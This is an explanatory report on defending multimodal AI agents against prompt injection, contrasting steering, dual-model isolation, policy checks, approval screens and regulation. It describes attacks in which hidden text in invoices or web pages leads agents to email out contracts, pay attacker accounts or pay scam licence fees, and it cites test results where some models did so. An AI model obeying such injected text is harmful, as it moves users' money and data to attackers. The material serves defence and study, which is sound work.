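Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, points out that ARGUS and similar methods have not been tested on agents against an attacker who knows about the defence. The paper tests CounterSteer, a steering defence for text, against such an attacker. The defence subtracts a fixed vector from the model's internal state at every token of a tool result, whether or not the text looks suspicious, so there is no detector to evade. Across five open models, it reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%, and the models kept 93–100% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks. On the two most thoroughly tested models, an adaptive attacker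 succeeded 17.5% and 18.8% of the time, compared with 67% and 73% without the defence.

That is a substantial improvement, but a success rate near one in five is still high for an agent that can send money. CounterSteer also gives only partial protection when the attacker changes a detail of a legitimate action, such as the account number in a payment the user requested. Russinovich found no detectable sign that the model would use the false detail until it was writing the tool call, after the steering had acted. In these tests, only fine-tuning the model to rank instructions stopped such attacks. None of these methods addresses data injection, such as a forged invoice that simply states the wrong account number.

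### Whether more capable models are more robust

Newer models often do better in tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor, and Jia and colleagues found that the newer SigLIP2 encoders handled misleading labels and difficult photographs better than CLIP. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in material that agents read, reports an average attack success rate of 19.6%. The rate was much higher for two small models, GPT-4o-mini (33.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (41.9%).

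However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and attacks on it succeeded only 8.4% of the time. This suggests that the developer's training matters at least as much as size. Haiku's resistance had a drawback, though. It completed 75.0% of its tasks normally but only 52.6% under attack, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt its work would often have succeeded.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and conceal it. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The rate depended more on the model's family and training method than on its general capability. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on others in 44% to 81% of cases, but attacks that worked on less robust models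 rarely worked on more robust ones. Testing a robust model with attacks developed on a less robust one could therefore make it look safer than it is.

There is less evidence from altered pictures. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, found that Llama 3.2 Vision answered fewer questions correctly than LLaVA on ordinary pictures but lost less accuracy under attack. The more accurate model therefore isn't always the more stable one, although a model with a lower starting score also has less accuracy to lose.

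Some abilities make models easier to attack. GPT-4o followed false road signs more often than a weaker model, probably because it read them better, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed text too faint to affect competing models. Developers can't fix this by making the models worse at reading, because that would also make them less useful for processing documents.

Attackers benefit from more capable models too. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks in their search. In the moderation tests by Jian, Cui and colleagues, a strong rewriting model got far more harmful posts past the moderator than a smaller one. A defence that survives this year's automated attacks will need retesting when attackers have a better model to write them.

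## Limiting the damage a misled model can do

No filter or training method tested so far stops every attack, so operators also have to design their systems to limit the damage a misled model can do. This is called containment. Suppose a model reads the wrong bank account number on a supplier's invoice. If the model is only drafting a summary, an accountant can correct the error before anyone acts on it, but an agent that can make payments would send the money to a stranger.

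*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls for constraining agents so that once they have read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so it recommends narrower ones.

Suppose the paper supplier's invoice carries two attacks. Hidden text tells the agent to email the company's contracts to an outside address, and the visible payment details contain the attacker's account number. *A2AS* (2025) describes a similar fraud, in which a hidden instruction makes an assistant replace the vendor's account number. It points out that employees can't check such details on every invoice.

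### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) developed this idea into a working system, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains. With the invoice, such a system would work as follows:

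1. The user asks the agent to pay today's invoice from the paper supplier. A planning model receives this request and a list of tools, but never the invoice.
2. The planning model writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
3. A second model reads the invoice. It has no tools and may return only typed fields, in this case a number and a string in the format of a bank account number.
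4. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the fields without showing them to the planning model and records that they came from an untrusted source.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the call against a policy, such as a rule that payments may go only to approved accounts. If the check fails, the software blocks the call or asks the user.

The order to email the contracts fails because the program has no step that sends email. Even if the reading model fully obeys the hidden text, it can return only an amount and an account number. This protection works just as well when the order is part of an image, because it doesn't require anyone to detect the hidden text.

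The false account number gets through the first four steps. It belongs to a real account and has the right format, so the program would run as planned and pay the attacker. Willison's original design had this weakness, and CaMeL added the record of sources and the policy check to address it. For the check to help, the code has to compare the number with a record the sender can't change, such as the account the company confirmed when it first dealt with the supplier, rather than with another number in the same email.

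Isolation therefore protects an agent's choice of actions, but it doesn't ensure that the data the agent extracts is correct. It can't catch a digit misread because of altered pixels, or a false degree listed in a resume's hidden text, because the result is still a valid field.

### What the policy check costs

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks. According to *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), CaMeL cut successful attacks to zero for some models. In its main configuration, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Across six model configurations, the drop in completed tasks ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points.

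In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, with and without its policy checks. They paired 16 tasks with nine attacks, giving 144 combinations. In 97 of these, the attack needs an action that the plan would never contain, so isolation alone should normally stop it. In the other 47, the plan already includes an action the attacker could misuse, such as a payment.

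| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no policy checks | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, with policy checks | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, no policy checks | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, with policy checks | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The attack totals differ because some runs didn't finish. The checks don't seem worthwhile here, since they cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped only a handful of attacks. But most of AgentDojo's attacks give the agent orders, which isolation already handles well. The checks would probably help more against senders who only supply false details.

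Two of the five successes came from a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, so the file's contents could again determine what the agent did. A request to "do what the invoice's cover letter asks" could have the same effect.

Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, whose planning model can approve using a particular untrusted value before anyone has read it. With this option, the agent completed 65% to 75% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The same attack succeeded in the original evaluation of CaMeL, whose developers treat it as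 outside the system's scope.

### Checking the account number

Yu and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which payments to allow. Progent uses a language model to derive rules from each user request. One request, to pay a bill stored in a file, didn't name an account, so the rules couldn't exclude the attacker's account. Their own system, NOMOS, converts a company's written policy into fixed rules, one of which allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in past transactions.

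In the banking tests, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without a defence, 5.6% with Progent and never with NOMOS. But NOMOS also blocked payment of the genuine bill in the file, because the bill's account number appeared nowhere else. A company would have the same problem with every new supplier and would need a separate way to confirm the account before paying, such as calling a number that doesn't come from the invoice.

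A rule that allows payments only to known accounts can still let an attack through. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent an injected payment to someone the user had paid before. The code should therefore check that the account belongs to the supplier the user named. It should also compare the amount with the purchase order, since a genuine supplier can send an inflated bill.

These checks can also be faulty. When Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from two written policies, 37% of the proposed rules for one policy and 13% for the other were defective. One rule required customers to prove their identity before any action, which blocked the tools that check identity. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking treated an untrusted value as trusted once the program had inserted it into a longer piece of text.

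### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

Some companies divide work among agents, perhaps with one reading invoices and another making payments. If the first agent's output becomes the second agent's request, text from the invoice reaches the second agent's planning model as a trusted instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrated this with agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but an instruction hidden in a database made the last agent also email the summary to an outsider.

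Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the remedy. Almost all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but they caution that the attacks may simply have been weak.

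On a separate set of professional tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. This loss may shrink as models get better at planning. The remedy lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average. All these tests ran without policy checks, so they provide no evidence about false account numbers.

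Isolation is harder for an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, because it normally looks at the screen before choosing each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a complete program in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. A separate VLM looks at the screen and returns descriptions or the position of a button. Another isolated model checks whether the description matches the expectation written into the plan, and its yes-or-no answer determines which branch runs. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks.

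Foerster and colleagues report that the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. They measured this on 109 tasks, apparently those that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, and counted a task as complete if any of five attempts worked. On a single attempt, the isolated agent completed 28% of the tasks. An operator who can't tell which of five attempts worked would get less than the 57% figure suggests.

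An attacker can't add a step to such a program but can still influence which branch runs and where the agent clicks. In one test, the plan included closing any cookie notice, so the agent clicked an advertising banner that imitated one. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm the reading, but neither reliably prevented such attacks. A policy check is also difficult to write here because a click contains only a position on the screen, whereas a payment call contains an account number that code can look up.

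### Meta's Rule of Two

A simpler form of containment is to limit which abilities an agent has at the same time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating with the outside. An agent may have at most two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it must work under supervision, which can be human approval or another reliable check.

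The invoice agent has all three, since it reads a supplier's document, can access the company's accounts and files, and makes payments. The company could let it prepare payments but not release them. It could also accept invoices only from trusted senders, although that would fail if someone broke into a supplier's email account.

The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't require anyone to predict the attack. But it only limits what an agent can do and doesn't check what the agent has read. An agent can draft a payment with a false account number without breaking the rule, which leaves the person who releases the payment as the only protection. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer, and that a compliant design can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

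Meta also allows an agent to change its abilities during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before opening internal files. Starting a new session is a weaker safeguard if the agent can save files. Chen and colleagues' attack on a chat agent changed stored settings that loaded at the next launch.

### Whether people notice what they approve

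Meta relies on human approval for the riskiest agents, but experiments suggest that people often approve actions they should stop.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's proposed actions. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so an approval prompt that shows only this last step looks harmless.

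The four groups of 20 volunteers saw different amounts of information:

| Approval screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

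More information clearly helped, but the gap between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. They may do worse at work, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe and real attacks are much rarer.

Letting people set permission rules in advance may not help them block an AI agent's excessive actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no professional software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who decided on each action separately let about 40% of those seven through, while people who had set their own rules let through about 60%. The rules mostly postponed the decision, since participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved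 most of the excessive actions when asked. No attacker was involved, and some participants may have found the extra actions useful.

Frequent prompts make the problem worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. An Anthropic test described by Hyrax provides stronger evidence. People stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Hyrax's account is second-hand, and Anthropic was using the results to promote the classifier, but the decline fits what users and researchers call approval fatigue.

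Some people turn off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to proceed automatically. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

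Designers can reduce approval prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can act without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%, but notes that it works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Designers can also have the user approve a whole plan instead of each step. This would let the user catch an unexpected plan to email contracts, but not a false account number, because "pay the account on the invoice" looks reasonable either way.

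For invoices, the system would use people's attention better by asking them only when the code finds a mismatch. If a company pays 1,000 invoices a month and 20 have an account number that differs from its records, someone can investigate those 20 properly. The screen should show both numbers side by side, and the employee should contact the supplier using details already on file.

### Limits that a robot's model can't change

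A robot's designer can limit its movements regardless of the commands from its planning model. These limits are useful because the robot often moves too quickly for a person to approve each action, and the model cannot ignore the scene, since some of the signs in it are genuine.

A separate controller can cap the robot's speed and force and keep it inside a fixed area. Halving an arm's maximum speed cuts the energy of a possible collision by three-quarters, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. A laser scanner or radar can trigger the brakes when something comes too close. These protections are independent of the model only if it can't change their settings and they don't rely on its reading of the camera image.

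In the corridor experiment by Burbano and colleagues, a distance sensor connected directly to the brakes could have stopped the small car before it reached the vehicle in its way, however GPT-4o interpreted the printed sign. The sensor wouldn't help if a false sign sent the car down an empty but forbidden road. To prevent that, the car would need a map of permitted routes that a sign can't alter, and a drone would similarly need a list of approved landing sites.

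A designer could also let signs make the robot more cautious but never less. A sign could then slow or stop the robot, but could not raise its speed limit or cancel a distance warning. Pranksters could still stop a delivery robot with a fake stop sign. The rule also doesn't cover some useful signs, such as diversion signs around a roadblock, which change the robot's route but not how cautious it is.

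Safety limits protect people nearby but don't ensure that the robot can finish its task. If an adversarial patch makes a robot arm freeze, the arm may be safe, but the attack still stops the production line. Stopping can be dangerous for a drone in flight or a car in fast traffic, so those machines need a safe fallback that doesn't depend on the misled model, such as landing at an approved site or pulling over.

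### A second signal for uploads

Isolating the model does little to protect a screening system, because the model usually returns only a verdict. Platforms treat a picture as safe if the model accepts it, a form of trust that Zhang and colleagues call "compliance authority".

A platform can reduce this dependence by adding a signal that the uploader can't change by altering pixels, such as viewer reports or the account's history. A second image classifier is a less independent check, since the same altered images misled both detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested. The platform can also show pictures from new accounts to a small audience at first, which limits the harm from a wrong approval but delays honest newcomers.

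A human reviewer can restore a wrongly blocked picture on appeal, but someone whose account is suspended can lose income or contacts in the meantime. It therefore makes sense to wait for human review before suspending an account over a single automated decision, unless the suspected material is serious enough to justify acting at once.

### What a signed photograph proves

Some cameras can calculate a short digital fingerprint of a photograph's file and sign it with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the file has changed. If a seller alters the pixels of a signed product photograph to mislead a shopping agent, the check fails.

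Ordinary edits such as cropping or resizing also invalidate the original signature, unless the editing software records the change and adds its own signature. A missing or broken signature is therefore weak evidence of an attack, especially while most cameras don't sign their pictures. A platform that accepted only signed photographs would exclude many honest users.

A valid signature shows that a device with a particular key produced the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was genuine. A camera will sign a photograph of a forged road sign, an adversarial patch or a picture on a computer screen. An attacker who extracts the key can sign any file. For a robot, signing can reveal tampering between the camera and the model, but it can't reveal the attacks with printed signs and patches, because those change the scene in front of the lens.

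The same limit applies to a signed invoice. The signature can show that the file came from someone with the supplier's key, which would expose any change a fraudster had made to the account number along the way. The company still has to compare the invoice with its own order and delivery records, because the signature can't show that the supplier delivered the paper or charged the agreed price.

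## Should robustness be a condition of deployment?

Companies already test multimodal models against attacks, and some publish the results. A production requirement goes further by making deployment depend on the result. The operator specifies the attacker it has in mind and the level of failure it will accept. Testers then try to exceed that level, and the operator does not deploy the system if they succeed. After release, the operator watches for attacks and repeats the test when the system changes. A named person or company is responsible for all of this.

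When a vendor reports a 2% attack success rate, that measurement is part of a requirement only if a higher rate, such as 3%, would have stopped the release.

### The argument for a requirement

The case for making robustness a condition of deployment rests on five premises:

1. Outsiders shape what the model reads in normal operation.
2. The model's reading has consequences before a person checks it.
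3. Some outsiders can mislead the model and have a reason to do so.
4. Containment can't absorb every misreading.
5. Testers can specify and measure robustness well enough to decide a release.

If all five claims are true, an operator who releases a system without a robustness requirement takes a risk that a test could have revealed. The argument is strongest where the risk falls on other people. A company that pays a false invoice loses its own money, so it already has a reason to test, whereas a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot never agreed to the risk and had no way to inspect the robot beforehand.

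### Who supplies the input, and who checks the reading

A robustness requirement would add little where an operator can keep outsiders away from the model. A company could make suppliers log in and type each amount into a form, and a factory could keep its robot behind a fence. But many companies use multimodal models because their documents arrive in all sorts of layouts from people they don't control. A login also shows who sent an invoice but not whether it is fraudulent. An upload filter can't exclude strangers, because it exists to screen their pictures.

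The operator could instead have a person check each reading, but Hossain and colleagues found that people often approve actions they should stop. A company could also hold every payment for two days, but this helps only if something reveals the mistake in that time, and the real supplier probably won't complain about missing money until weeks later. The premise about unchecked consequences is false where someone compares the reading with a separate record in time, as an accountant does by phoning a supplier before paying, but it holds for most systems that companies buy to save that work.

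### Attacks on the open web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Software searched for well-known phrases, Gemini classified each one as in or out of place on its page, and people checked the results. The Gemini step was needed because most of the phrases came from articles about prompt injection.

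Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, requests about how to summarise a page, or attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. One site lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and others to make agents delete the user's files. Most of the instructions seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking, and few used the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

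The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Growth at that pace would triple the number in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0), but three months is a short period, and Google doesn't give the totals, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. The search also couldn't find attacks that avoided the usual phrases, as the EchoLeak email did, and the archive leaves out most social media. The apparent lack of skill may therefore partly reflect how Google searched.

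Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a similar search by the security company Forcepoint. Forcepoint found one page containing a complete PayPal transaction, with instructions for any agent able to make payments. Several sites shared the same templates, which Forcepoint regards as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

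*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, examines two real cases. In one, a scammer published documentation for a fake programming library and pushed it up the search rankings. The scammer used hidden text and metadata to tell AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler sent its own agent to the site using 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models. It ran in a sandbox without real money or a spending limit.

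There is no evidence that anyone's agent paid the scam page in real use. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small amount the page requested. Card payments would not have appeared in the wallet.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to treat it as the official site. GPT-5.4 treated it as legitimate when Zscaler supplied other web pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when the fake site was the only page supplied. None of the 26 models did so when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

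Zscaler and Forcepoint sell protection against such attacks, but the pages they describe show that people are trying to make money from the attacks. These attackers all used text, and none needed to alter an image. The evidence about motive also varies between document processing, content screening and robotics. Job applicants and at least one litigant have hidden text in documents, and platforms deal with users who disguise banned content. The sign and patch attacks on robots were researchers' own experiments, so the premise about attackers is weakest for robotics.

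### The simpler-means objection

Critics have long argued that real attackers would choose something easier than calculating changes to pixels. Gilmer and colleagues questioned the usual assumptions about attackers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar objection in its title. Zhang and colleagues concede that physical stickers or unusual inputs often achieve the same result. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can take the sign down. A fraudster can send a false invoice to the accounts department, a method that worked long before companies had AI.

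This is a good objection to a requirement that covers only tiny pixel changes. But models are also misled by simple methods, such as a hidden list of skills, a printed sign or a blurred photograph. The objection is therefore a reason to start testing with simple attacks rather than to skip the test.

Attackers also benefit from invisible changes in some settings. Zhang and colleagues argue that an obvious alteration would reveal the attack when a user looks at the picture while reading the model's answer. For example, a seller who wants a shopping agent to mistake a cheap watch for a Rolex can't put a Rolex logo on the photograph without buyers noticing.

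The effort an attack requires can also change quickly. Google expects more attacks because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers have begun to automate their work. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that researchers described in the 1990s. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. AI agents may not follow the same pattern, but the example shows that an early period with few attacks is weak evidence of safety.

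The critics are largely right about adversarial patches, which are hard to make for a robot whose model is private. The manufacturer of such a robot should spend most of a limited testing budget on testing how it responds to false signs.

### What containment leaves over

A stronger objection is that a well-contained system doesn't need a robust model. If ordinary code pays only confirmed accounts and checks every amount against an order, a misread invoice causes only a delay. This is correct wherever the code can compare each important value with a record that the sender can't change.

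Many of a model's readings can't be checked against a separate record. A photograph of a dented car, for example, may be an insurer's only evidence of the damage. An upload filter outputs only a verdict, and no later step checks it unless the platform adds one.

Attackers can also work within the limits. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the scammers may have asked for only $1 to $5 to stay below the spending limits of typical agents. A $20 cap would protect each owner from large losses, but it would not block a $3 payment. If the scam took $3 from each of 10,000 agents, it would collect $30,000 without any owner losing enough to investigate.

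### Whether any system could pass

Perhaps no model will meet a serious robustness requirement soon. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on." David C thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and adaptive attacks have broken most published defences. On this view, a requirement would either ban useful products or be too lenient to protect anyone.

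Willison gives a different reason to distrust any stated level of robustness. He argues that a security filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker needs only one that gets through and will keep trying until they find it.

The best reply is that a robustness requirement should apply to the whole system. NVIDIA points out that a system's security depends on much more than its model, including checks on inputs and outputs and separate safety controls. The operator can then count harmful outcomes, such as money sent to the wrong account, rather than every misreading by the model.

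This also makes testing easier, because testers can assume that the attack on the model has already succeeded. They replace the model's output with one an attacker would want and observe what the rest of the system does. If the payment code still refuses an unconfirmed account, the decision to release doesn't depend on knowing how often someone can fool the model. Testers can do this now with ordinary software methods.

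It also answers Willison wherever the barrier is a fixed rule, because an attacker can't get around the rule with better wording. The attacker would have to find a mistake in the code or a harmful action that the rule permits.

The reply doesn't work where the model's own judgement is the barrier, as in upload screening. There, an operator can only state how much effort a successful attack takes. Buyers of safes accept this kind of rating. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, rates some safes by whether they withstand an attack with common tools for 15 or 30 minutes, so a jeweller can choose one that should hold until the guards arrive. Similarly, a filter that usually withstands 50 attempts is useful if the platform suspends an account after 20, but much less useful if the uploader can practise on a copy of the filter.

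Passing a test shows only that one team failed to cause harm, so an operator could pass by hiring a weak team. The testers therefore need to be independent, know how the defences work and try enough cases. If the true failure rate against these testers were 1%, 300 representative cases would produce no failures only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so a result with no failures is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. If one case failed, the testers would need about 475 cases in total for equally strong evidence. Neither result would cover attacks invented after the test.

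Passing an imperfect test is still enough evidence for a release decision, provided the operator treats the pass as temporary. Such a test will reveal an agent that obeys a plain instruction in a picture, which the text-only tests where GPT-5.5 scored perfectly would have missed. Some systems will fail whatever their designers try. David C accepts this and writes that a language model may not suit a use whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

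### Where some failures are acceptable

Forcepoint considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise pages, but a high-impact target if it can send email, run commands or make payments. The same weakness can therefore justify a strict test in a product that can take such actions and no test in one that only summarises.

Suppose a firm uses a model to sort 10,000 receipts a month into expense categories, and one in 1,000 contains a trick that always makes the model choose the wrong category. If each of the ten mistakes costs $5 to correct, the firm loses $50 a month. A $20,000 security test that prevented every mistake would take more than 33 years to pay for itself, so the firm should skip the test and correct the receipts.

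This reasoning holds only if someone finds the mistakes and can undo them. Even a text summary can cause permanent harm if it wrongly calls a medicine safe in pregnancy. A tool whose errors do little harm can also become dangerous when the firm connects it to something else, such as a system that reimburses employees automatically. The firm should therefore record its decision to accept the risk and review that decision when the system gains a new ability.

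If a model catches more false invoices than clerks do, a requirement that delays its release could increase fraud, so it makes sense to compare a system with the process it would replace. The comparison has to account for repetition. A trick that fools one copy of a model will probably work on every other copy, even if it might not fool every clerk. A model with the same average error rate as the clerks can therefore expose a company to a larger sudden loss.

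### The EU AI Act

The clearest legal demand for robustness is in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit weaknesses to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

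Unlike most research on attacks, Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses "robustness" for resilience to errors and faults and covers deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a related distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unexpected output.

Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but its general wording about outsiders who exploit weaknesses seems to cover an instruction hidden in a resume. A false degree in hidden text is less certain to be covered, because the applicant had permission to submit the file and the model did what the recruiter asked.

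The article sets no numerical level. Providers decide what level is appropriate, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Most providers also assess themselves. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Act's list of high-risk uses that may need an outside assessor.

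That list includes software that filters job applications, but not software that pays invoices or screens uploads for a platform. Article 15 therefore covers only part of multimodal models' document processing and hardly any of their content screening.

The July amendment also postponed these duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a resume screener before December 2027 may keep selling that model afterwards without meeting Article 15, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

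One new rule makes resistance to misuse a condition of sale a year before Article 15 applies. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the amendment's introduction, the ban can cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must take account of foreseeable ways around them. Zhang and colleagues got Grok's generator to undress women in pictures by altering the pixels. The women were AI-generated, so the ban doesn't protect them, but a provider would now find it hard to call the method unforeseeable.

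### Robots and the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a machine's control system to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Placing a false sign in front of a robot's camera is plausibly a foreseeable attempt, now that researchers have shown that such signs work. Another provision protects safety-critical software and data against corruption, but it probably doesn't cover false signs, because they corrupt neither.

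Under the regulation, a manufacturer that can't fully meet a safety requirement with current technology must come as close as possible. Some machines also need a certificate from an independent assessor, who must refuse it if the machine falls short. Authorities can later order a dangerous machine off the market, even if it complies with the rules. These provisions include most elements of a production requirement, but they don't set a level of resistance to attack.

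*UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), by the law firm Gowling WLG, states that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need independent certification. The regulation's wording is narrower. It refers to "self-evolving behaviour", so a manufacturer could argue that a model whose weights never change after sale does not evolve.

The July amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* warns of a two-year gap and gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker. The concern is reasonable, but the AI Act's duties for regulated products have been postponed to the same date. That postponement caused most of the gap, and moving the machinery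 requirements to the Machinery Regulation will add to it only if the Commission misses its deadline.

Manufacturers also have a practical complaint. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that there are no standards yet for AI under the regulation, although its safety requirements apply in full. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions to December 2027. The July amendment did not change the January date.

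### Guidance from NIST, OWASP and the NCSC

Security agencies and professional groups offer more specific advice, but nobody has to follow it. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST advises organisations to evaluate a system's security and decide whether deployment should proceed, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models.

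David C's advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre comes closest to a design rule. When a model processes material from an outsider, its privileges should drop to the outsider's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. He recommends fixed safeguards that don't depend on the model, and warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He also suggests logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early failures may give a warning.

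### A sample requirement for each job

The numbers below are illustrations, not levels that any law or agency has set. An operator would adjust them to the possible harm.

| | Invoice agent | Warehouse robot | Upload filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A supplier who knows the design and has 1,000 attempts per invoice | A visitor with a printer and a copy of the robot's model | A user with image software, open encoders and 20 attempts per picture |
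| Accepted level | Wrong account or amount paid in under 1% of cases | No movement outside the permitted area or above the speed limit near people | Under 10% of banned pictures pass |
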